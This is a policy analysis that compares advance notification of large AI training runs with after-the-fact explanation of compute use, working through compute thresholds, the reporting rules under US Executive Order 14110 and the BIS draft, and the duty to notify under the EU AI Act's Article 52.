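# Advance notification of large AI training runs compared with after-the-fact explanation of compute use

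## What does each kind of rule ask for, and when?

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. Governments that want to oversee such models have looked to computing power, partly because an outsider can estimate how much of it a developer used without seeing the model, its code or its data. Under advance notification, a developer must tell an authority about a training run before it starts, but doesn't need permission to go ahead. (A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by learning from data.) Under after-the-fact explanation, the developer starts when it likes and accounts for its computing use afterwards, often only when somebody asks.

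Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100, and its electricity meter shows that nearly all of them ran hard throughout last month. The reading doesn't show what the chips were used for because, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out, developers may use the same buildings to experiment on models, train them and serve them to users. If the law required advance notification, the authority would already have a filing from before the month began, with the planned size and dates of any large run, and could compare it with the electricity use. If the law relied on after-the-fact explanation, an official would have to write to the operator and wait for an answer, and before replying the operator would know what the authority had noticed. But nobody would have had to file anything in the months when nothing looked odd.

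### The life of a training run

A developer knows more about its training run as the start approaches, which limits how early it can file a useful report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what a developer typically knows at each point up to the end of training. It is the source of the timings below for planning, design, trial runs, booking and completion. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run, which builds a model's general abilities. A threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

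| Stage | Usual timing | What a developer could report | Drawback of a duty here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before the start | Most compute it could use, approximate model size | Very uncertain figures |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still rough |
| Small trial runs | 2–6 weeks before | Estimates that experiments support | Method may still change |
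| Booking the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed hardware | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| Start of pre-training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Developer has already committed the money |
| Crossing the threshold | Hours to weeks after the start | Running total of compute | Run is under way |
| Completion | 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Too late to prevent the training |
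| Internal use | From completion, or earlier with partly trained versions | Test results, what staff do with the model | Model already exists and is at work |
| Release | When the developer chooses | Safeguards, intended users | Misses models that stay in-house |

Erben and colleagues favour notification when the developer books its chips. By then the developer has finished its trial runs and fixed the configuration, but has not yet spent most of the compute. The amount of warning this gives is less clear than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the study, they write that a developer can typically be sure of passing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. They also recommend a first notice when the developer settles its compute allocation, which they put at three to four weeks before. The warning would therefore be between a few days and a month.

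The stages also depend on a run having a beginning. Some developers may move towards continuous training, in which a model keeps learning and compute accumulates with no obvious start date. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should apply once a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. A related difficulty arises when one company further trains a model that another company has trained. The total compute can pass the threshold even though neither company's share does, and the second company may be the only one able to know this.

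### Size, content and purpose

A declaration is a formal report to an authority about compute or its use, made before or after that use. It can cover a run's size (how many chips, on which dates, how much computation), its content (the code and the data) and its purpose. A verifier, the authority or state that checks the declaration, can check some of these much more fully than others.

The size of a training run is the easiest detail to establish. A developer can calculate it from the hardware or from the model. For most current language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trains. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this shortcut gives 3.8×10^25 operations, and a more detailed count gives 4.06×10^25. Erben and colleagues would have developers report both the hardware figure and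 the model figure. The two can differ by a factor of two without any misreporting, so only a large gap, which they put at more than tenfold, would count as evidence of it. A company that rents out chips also has billing records that limit how much compute its customer could have used.

Checking what a workload (any job that runs on a set of chips) actually did can expose more of the operator's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator reports enough about a workload for a verifier to repeat part of it in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared job is very probably the one that ran. The data centre could in principle report only "match" or "no match", but it would be hard to build one that rivals would both trust.

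A verifier has nothing comparable to repeat when checking a run's purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful test of what a verifier can hope to check, which is whether the rule can be stated in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code. A developer's intention is not such a property. Pre-training builds general abilities, so the same code and data could lead to a tutoring service or to a tool for breaking into networks, depending on what the developer does afterwards. A developer can also declare its purpose honestly in March and change its mind in June, and inspecting the March run would not reveal a false statement.

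The usual way around the problem is to check content and infer purpose from it. For military use, Baker and colleagues translate a rule that restricts large models specialised for military purposes into limits on data, such as limits on training with weapons data. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, because small models may be enough for narrow military applications, and rules on large-scale compute don't cover them.

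A statement of purpose can still help a verifier catch a contradiction, for example if a developer declares a model for predicting the shapes of proteins but the training data turn out to be chat logs and computer code. This works best for narrow purposes, because "a general-purpose assistant" is consistent with almost any data and is also a true description of most of the largest runs. Erben and colleagues mention that cloud companies' identity checks on customers could also record the purpose of their compute use, but such a record would show only what the customer told the company. Under the US and EU rules on large training runs, developers mainly report size and conduct rather than purpose.

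### Four kinds of duty

Under prior approval, a run may not start until an authority agrees. The application could be identical to a filing under advance notification, but if the authority does not reply, a developer that has only to notify can start on the planned day, while one that needs approval must wait. Scher and Thiergart discuss a version of prior approval that works through the hardware. A regulator would license each chip for a set period or a set amount of compute, and would renew the licence only if the operator met its conditions. If the licence lapsed, the chip would not run.

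Operators submit routine reports on past compute use at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The operator of the imagined data centre might keep a register of every large workload and submit it each quarter. Because every operator files, a missing report is easy to notice, and operators can't infer from having to file what the authority is worried about.

Under explanation on request, an operator has to explain its compute use only when the authority asks. This is the lightest duty when requests are rare, but somebody must first notice something that prompts a request, perhaps from satellite pictures, power use or an employee's tip. It also depends on old records. If the law did not require the operator to keep logs, an authority that asks eight months later will get whatever records happen to survive, along with an account the operator wrote in response to the request.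 The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation that the authorities can then ask for.

These duties can apply to the same run. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the developer allocates the chips, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The early notice lets the authority prepare, and the later ones give it information about risk that nobody has before the model exists.

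### How large is "large"?

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run. The EU's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the US scheme under Executive Order 14110 had one at 10^26, ten times higher. From the hardware side the sum is a multiplication:

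training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100 with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. That figure assumes the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training does not use this shortcut, so the relevant peak is half that, about 989 trillion.

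At 40% utilisation, the imagined data centre therefore performs

100,000 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4×10^19 FLOP a second.

Dividing 10^25 by this speed gives about 250,000 seconds, or roughly 3 days. Reaching 10^26 takes about 29 days, though this varies from under 20 days to more than 58 across the whole range of utilisation. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, so it would halve the time at the same utilisation.

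The month's compute comes to just over 10^26 FLOP. If all of it went into one run, that run passed the EU threshold of 10^25 on the third day and the US threshold of 10^26 on the thirtieth. The chips could equally have done ten runs that each stopped just short of 10^25 and so passed neither threshold, or no training at all. To show that no run above 10^25 took place, an operator has to account for a little over 90% of the chips' working time, because a tenth of the month is enough for such a run.

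Those numbers describe a large data centre in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, from August 2026, estimates that the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.11 million H100s. At the same 40% utilisation, a run using the whole site would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 6 hours and 10^26 in a little over two and a half days. The largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That run would take nearly five months at the imagined data centre and about 13 days at Colossus 2.

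Real runs will usually be slower than this. Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that operators can run many workloads in parallel or divide a site among users, and Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor. But dividing a site makes its monthly compute use harder to interpret. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

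Clusters are now fast enough that if a developer must report a run once it crosses 10^25 FLOP, and has even a few days to do so, the run may also cross 10^26 before the report arrives. If notice is meant to come before most of the computing, the duty to report has to apply before the run starts. Faster clusters also mean that explanations given afterwards have to be more precise. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use less than 1% of the chips' time in a month at Colossus 2, so an account that left 1% of that time unexplained could omit the run entirely.

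A threshold on the size of a training run is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart use it because nobody yet knows how to define dangerous development directly, and they expect it to get worse as better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less compute.

A fair comparison of advance notification and after-the-fact explanation must consider proof, prevention, burden and confidentiality. On proof, Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into checking that declared uses of compute match the developer's description and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A rule may help with one and do little for the other. Prevention depends on whether the warning comes early enough to act on and whether the authority has any power to act. The burden includes delay and paperwork for developers and time for the officials who must read the submissions. Confidentiality is a concern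 both before and after a run, because an early filing reveals a developer's plans and a later check may require access to its code and data.

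## What did the US reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 require?

The US scheme began on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. A dual-use foundation model is a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The order's examples include helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons and finding software flaws to attack.

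Companies had to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". First, they had to describe their "ongoing or planned activities" in training such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. Second, they had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they guarded them. Third, they had to give the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team results they had on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself.

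The order required companies to report their training plans before a run and their red-team results after the run had at least begun, so it combined advance notification with later explanation from the outset. It did not list the purpose of a run among the subjects to report. The definition of a dual-use foundation model comes closest, but it depends on what a model can do, regardless of its developer's intended use.

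Biden set interim thresholds and left the permanent ones to the Commerce Secretary. The main interim threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, which the data centre imagined earlier would reach in about 42 minutes. Both integer and floating-point operations counted, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by training with whole numbers.

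Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second. The imagined data centre is just below this threshold with 16-bit numbers and well above it with 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which to use. A cluster at the threshold takes about a month to perform 10^26 operations, so the government could have learned from the cluster reports where a reportable run could soon take place, even if no developer had declared one.

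Developers can also rent computing power. In section 4.2(c), Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers that used their services for training runs above 10^26 operations. Each report would have to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024, according to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described a broader aim. Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024) quotes her as wanting a report whenever a non-US entity trained a large language model on a US cloud.

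### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industries, began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported the same day that the survey was meant to give the government key information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects.

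Raimondo made the reporting rule sound like a standing duty. She said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, which cites the magazine *Wired*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called the exercise a pilot survey in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Officials also differed in public on whether the start of training was the moment that mattered. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) adds that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests.

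Little is known about what the companies sent. In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, noted in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that the government had made no details of the reporting requirements public. The most informative official account is a sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), which reports that by October 2024 companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The government therefore received some information about future training. But the department gave no names, numbers or dates, so an outsider can't tell whether any plan arrived before the run it described, or how long before.

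### The quarterly email and the questions after it

BIS published a proposal for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 11 September 2024. It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to report if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, were acquiring or building a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

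A developer would first have emailed BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January to identify the reportable activities it planned for the next six months. In its explanation of the rule, BIS added that the reports would also cover activities in the quarter just ended.

The draft set almost no requirements for this email's content. It did not require a start date, a compute estimate, a location or a statement of purpose. As the draft was worded, a sentence saying that the company planned one training run above the threshold before October might have been enough.

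BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the subjects named in the order: training activities and their protection, the ownership and security of the weights, red-team results, and other information about safety or risks to national security. BIS could also ask about anything else it thought relevant, as the draft stated that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. It could therefore have asked what a run was for, but did not have to. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, regards this flexibility as a main strength of the proposal, because BIS could change the questions as the technology changed. It also meant that a developer would not know everything it had to declare until after it had filed the email.

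If a filing was incomplete, BIS would notify the developer, which would have 14 days to send a corrected version and another 14 days each time the correction was still incomplete. If the answers were complete but unclear, BIS could ask for clarification, and the developer would have 7 days to respond but could request an extension. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send any of its questions.

A developer that had reported an activity but then had nothing further to report would have had to email BIS in each of the next seven quarters to affirm this. After seven consecutive affirmations, it could have stopped until it had something new to report. BIS would therefore have noticed if a known developer went quiet during those 21 months. A company that had never filed would not have had to send affirmations, so its silence could have meant either that it had no large runs or that it was hiding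 one.

The proposal also depended heavily on companies' honesty. The statute that BIS relied on allows inspections of records and premises, but the draft's procedure consisted only of emails, questions and answers. Companies that broke the rule could have faced civil and criminal penalties, according to Bullock. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted more sources of evidence. Its comment to BIS, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware.

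BIS changed the order's thresholds in ways that would have mattered for enforcement. It raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. It moved biological models to a separate survey. It also reworded the main threshold to cover the compute used in a training run instead of the compute used to train a model. If a developer pre-trained a model with 8×10^25 operations and refined it with another 4×10^25, the total of 1.2×10^26 would exceed the order's threshold, but neither stage alone would exceed the draft's. The draft left unclear whether the two stages counted as a single run. BIS might have argued that they did, because it defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including refinement after pre-training.

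### How advance notice could arrive after the run

Because the reporting dates were fixed, a developer could finish a training run before having to report it. Suppose a developer decides on 16 April to train a model, starts on 1 May and finishes on 30 May. The April deadline has just passed, so the developer first reports the run on 15 July, 46 days after it ended. If it had decided two days earlier, its email would have been due more than two weeks before the run started. The table follows both cases and assumes that BIS responds to each submission on the day it arrives.

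| Step | Decision on 14 April | Decision on 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| Email to BIS | 15 April | 15 July |
| Training | 1–30 May | 1–30 May |
| Answers to BIS's questions due | 15 May | 14 August |
| Corrected answers due, if incomplete | 29 May | 28 August |
| Clarifications due, if BIS wants them | 5 June | 4 September |

With the earlier decision, BIS hears about the run in time but gets its first answers halfway through training, before the developer can test the finished model. BIS would have to wait for the July filing and another round of questions to get those test results. With the later decision, BIS can ask about the finished model straight away, but the notice is then an after-the-fact explanation.

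How often this happened would have depended on what counted as a plan, which the draft did not define. If planning the infrastructure, 3 to 12 months ahead, counted as a plan to conduct the run, the six-month horizon would have worked well, because BIS would normally have heard about a run between three and six months before it started. But a developer that wanted to reveal as little as possible could have argued that it had no firm plan until it booked the chips, perhaps two weeks before the start. If these bookings were spread evenly over the year, about 85% of the runs would have begun before the next deadline. About half would also have finished by then if each lasted 30 days, and about four in five if each took less than three days, as a run of 10^26 operations now could at Colossus 2.

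BIS chose quarterly dates partly to make reporting easier for companies to plan. Requiring notice within a few days of a decision, or when the developer books its chips, would close most of the gap, but BIS would then have to handle filings whenever they arrived. Bullock reports that Anthropic, in its comment on the proposal, asked for filings every six months instead of every three. If the dates had been 15 April and 15 October, the government would not have heard about the run decided on 16 April until four and a half months after it ended.

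Even a timely email would not have let BIS stop a run, so any power to act had to come from other laws. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* suggests, for example, that the reports would alert the government to activities whose export to China it might want to restrict.

### How many companies, and how much work?

When it published the proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks for one person every quarter. The emails would take little of this time, so most of it would presumably be spent answering the questions. OpenAI asked BIS to limit the questions to standardised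 information relevant to national security, according to Bullock, and Anthropic asked for more time to answer them.

It was also unclear whether any model had passed the main threshold. In its Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing data that Epoch AI had published in April 2024. That wording allows for a few exceptions, and it doesn't cover models still in training or kept for a company's own use. The Commerce Department's account of October 2024 mentions plans for powerful models but not how much compute they involved, so neither statement shows whether a run passed 10^26 in the last months of the scheme. The low number of companies counts less against advance notification than it might seem, since a threshold just above existing models would catch the next generation while companies were still planning it.

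### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

For statutory authority to compel these reports, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helped the government secure supplies for the Korean War. Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information needed to enforce or administer it, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. BIS had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries. According to LawAI, BIS last surveyed AI in 1994.

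Critics argued that the Act had nothing to do with overseeing AI developers. At a hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress had meant the Act for securing munitions in wartime, and that the AI companies were not part of the defence supply chain. Raimondo answered that modern defence depends on technology such as AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones. The exchange appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, a libertarian group that later called on BIS to withdraw the rule, disagreed with Raimondo. It argued that the Act exists to increase production of things critical to defence when they are in short supply, and that there was no shortage of AI.

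Mehra (2025) developed the objection most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that the President may use it only to serve the Act's purpose of making goods and services critical to national defence available. In her view, the order's aims go far beyond this, since they include labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination and worker displacement. She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to conclude that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless the law is clear.

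BIS based its reasoning on the Act's definition of national defence, which includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to make their products much more capable. BIS reasoned that the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models, in case it had to stimulate development. The government also needed test results and security details to judge which models the defence industry could rely on, and information about dangerous capabilities to prepare for possible use by hostile states or terrorists.

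This answers Mehra better than it answers the foundation. She quotes broad social aims from the order's opening sections, but in section 4.2(a) itself Biden gave a narrower reason for the reports, which was to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence. Mehra also thinks courts would probably uphold an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She therefore disagrees with BIS largely about how closely the reports are tied to defence, and less about whether the Act can ever apply to AI developers.

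The reporting duty's indefinite duration was harder to defend from precedent. LawAI considered the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but pointed out that earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, while companies would now have to report for as long as they stayed above the threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have removed the problem.

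BIS's legal basis for the rule does not explain why the proposal did not require companies to state what their models were for. In a study of industry's ability to support national defence, BIS could easily have asked which models companies intended for defence work. Its explanation of the rule instead focuses on the number, performance and security of models.

No court decided the matter. Probably only a company subject to the rule could have sued, and Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting as such. He expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course.

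### The end of the scheme

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The comment period on the BIS proposal had closed only three months earlier, and BIS had not issued a final rule. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). No developer ever had to send a quarterly email, so there is no record of how early the emails would have arrived or what BIS would have done with them.

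The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order ended. In 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use it against Anthropic. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Biden's order made it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Biden had used only the Act's power to gather information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use its much stronger power to compel companies to act. By then, the government had turned to a voluntary framework for overseeing new models through disclosure and review before release. The Protect Democracy Project's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's unpublished text.

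## When must a developer notify the European Commission?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model passing a compute threshold or of learning that it will. A developer can therefore give advance notification of one run but report another only after the model has passed the threshold, depending on when it knew. The Act has no quarterly deadlines like those in the US draft, and developers do not need permission to train.

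Articles 51 and 52 set out the rule for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, such a model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which a developer can estimate before there is a model to test.

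*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text of the law, requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

### Why the duty reaches back before training

The second half of that phrase would have little effect if developers could not know their compute in advance. According to Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before training ends whether a model would pass the threshold.

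The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) draw a firmer rule from the recital. Because developers plan and allocate compute before the large pre-training run, they should estimate the model's total training compute before it starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, they should keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute throughout its life, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

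The guidelines go further than the recital, which covers only what developers can know before training is complete. They are not binding either, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. It would still be risky for a developer to argue that it knew nothing for certain until training was under way, because the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, whose test is whether the developer "can reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. A company that has booked 100,000 chips for a month can hardly claim that it did not foresee 10^25 FLOP. The BIS draft had no comparable test for when a developer had a plan to report.

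The test should also give earlier warning of larger runs. Grok 4 used about 50 times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning another run of that size would know it was going to pass the threshold long before settling the model's design, even if its compute forecast was wrong by a factor of two. Precise forecasts matter mainly to developers whose models will finish close to the threshold.

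Because the threshold applies to cumulative compute, a developer can't avoid it by splitting the work into stages. Under the guidelines, everything the same developer does to a model after pre-training is part of that model's development, a point the BIS draft left unclear. The developer must therefore notify the Commission once it can foresee that later refinement will take the model past the threshold. A different company that refines the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the Commission's online FAQ.

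The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, unchanged since the guidelines came out. The Commission appears not to have replaced the guidelines. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when advances in technology make that necessary. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. By then, tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

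### What the notice contains

The notice can be short, but it must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Under the guidelines, this means in particular the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3×10^25), and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations.

Neither the article nor the guidelines require the notice to include a start date, a location, a description of the training data or a statement of purpose. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming and roughly how large it will be. This is less than BIS could have asked for in its follow-up questions, though the Commission can request more later.

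A model's purpose has more influence on whether the developer has to notify at all, but the test is what the model can do. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP for a single task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather. These are not general-purpose models if they can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and the same reasoning would apply above 10^25 FLOP. A developer could not avoid notifying by saying that it had trained a model for transcription if the model also wrote good computer code.

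A model trained on DNA sequences would probably fall outside the rule, however large, because it would not generate language, images or video and could do only a narrow range of tasks. The US order, by contrast, set a lower threshold for such models than for others. The EU duty to notify therefore gives little warning about specialised biological models, some of which could be dangerous.

Developers must describe a model's intended tasks in the documentation they give to companies building products on it. The technical documentation they keep for the authorities also covers the training process, data and compute. These documents could help an official understand a finished model, but the documentation rules do not require developers to explain, before a run, why they are training the model.

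### What can happen within the two weeks

A developer can start training the day after it completes its estimate. The hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips takes about three days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the model can pass the threshold long before the notice is due. The table compares three developers that start pre-training in this data centre on 15 June. The third expects to finish just below the threshold, but decides on 1 September to train its model further.

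| | Estimate four weeks ahead | Estimate the day before | Further training planned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer first foresees passing 10^25 FLOP | 18 May | 14 June | 1 September |
| Pre-training starts | 15 June | 15 June | 15 June |
| Model passes 10^25 FLOP | 17 June | 17 June | During the further training |
| Last day for the notice | 1 June | 28 June | 15 September |
| Last day compared with the start | 14 days before | 13 days after | 92 days after |

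By 28 June, the second developer could have used about 4.4×10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. A run the size of Grok 4's could have finished at Colossus 2 by about the time the notice was due.

Two weeks is the maximum, but a developer that already has its estimate needs little time to send it, so waiting until the last day would be hard to reconcile with the words "without delay". However, the Act does not set a shorter deadline in days, and the guidelines do not require a developer to file before it starts training. Requiring notice at least a set number of days before the start would fix this for runs that the developer can foresee. The third developer had no reason in June to expect that its model would pass the threshold, so its notice would still be late unless the threshold for notification were lower than the one for the other duties.

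The Commission could also find it difficult to establish when a developer first foresaw the result. The second developer might have had a reliable estimate in May but formally recorded it only on 14 June. Emails, budget approvals and chip bookings could reveal this, but the Commission would have to ask for them, probably months later.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It usually does this by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer must provide the evidence, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

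Under the guidelines, the developer should provide what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast results on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, parameter count, amount and preparation of the data, training techniques, and tools the model will use. A developer that wants to leave the category therefore has reason to tell the Commission far more than one that accepts the classification.

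Before training, a developer can offer only forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller models, to argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Article 52 provides for these arguments to come with the notification, so a developer that files early must rely on weaker evidence than one that files late. A developer can request a reassessment after six months if the Commission designated its model on the Commission's own initiative or after an expert warning, but the article contains no similar route for a developer whose initial arguments have failed.

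The standard changes over time because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time the developer files. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained today with 1.5×10^25 FLOP would use about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute, so its developer might have a good case. If there are tens of models like this, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may have to study many detailed submissions about models that are far from the frontier. In June 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. Raising the threshold would reduce this work, but the Commission would no longer be notified automatically of smaller models that turned out to be unusually capable.

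A developer cannot use safeguards, existing or planned, to rebut the presumption. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. If promising safeguards were enough to leave the category, the developer would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. Once the Commission has classified the model, the developer can count its safeguards towards its duty to reduce risk.

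Filing arguments also does not suspend the developer's duties, which include testing the model for dangerous behaviour, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Suppose the first developer in the table files its arguments on 1 June and the Commission rejects them on 1 September. The developer will have owed these duties since 17 June at the latest, when the model passed the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments instead, the duties end only when it informs the developer. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If filing suspended the duties, a developer could file weak arguments simply to gain time.

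Even after an acceptance, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information provided proves to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission could therefore reopen the case if the developer's forecast turns out to be wrong once the model is finished.

### What the Commission can do afterwards

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

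Most of the Commission's powers apply after a developer has notified it or failed to do so. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the powers to demand documentation (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest AI developers.

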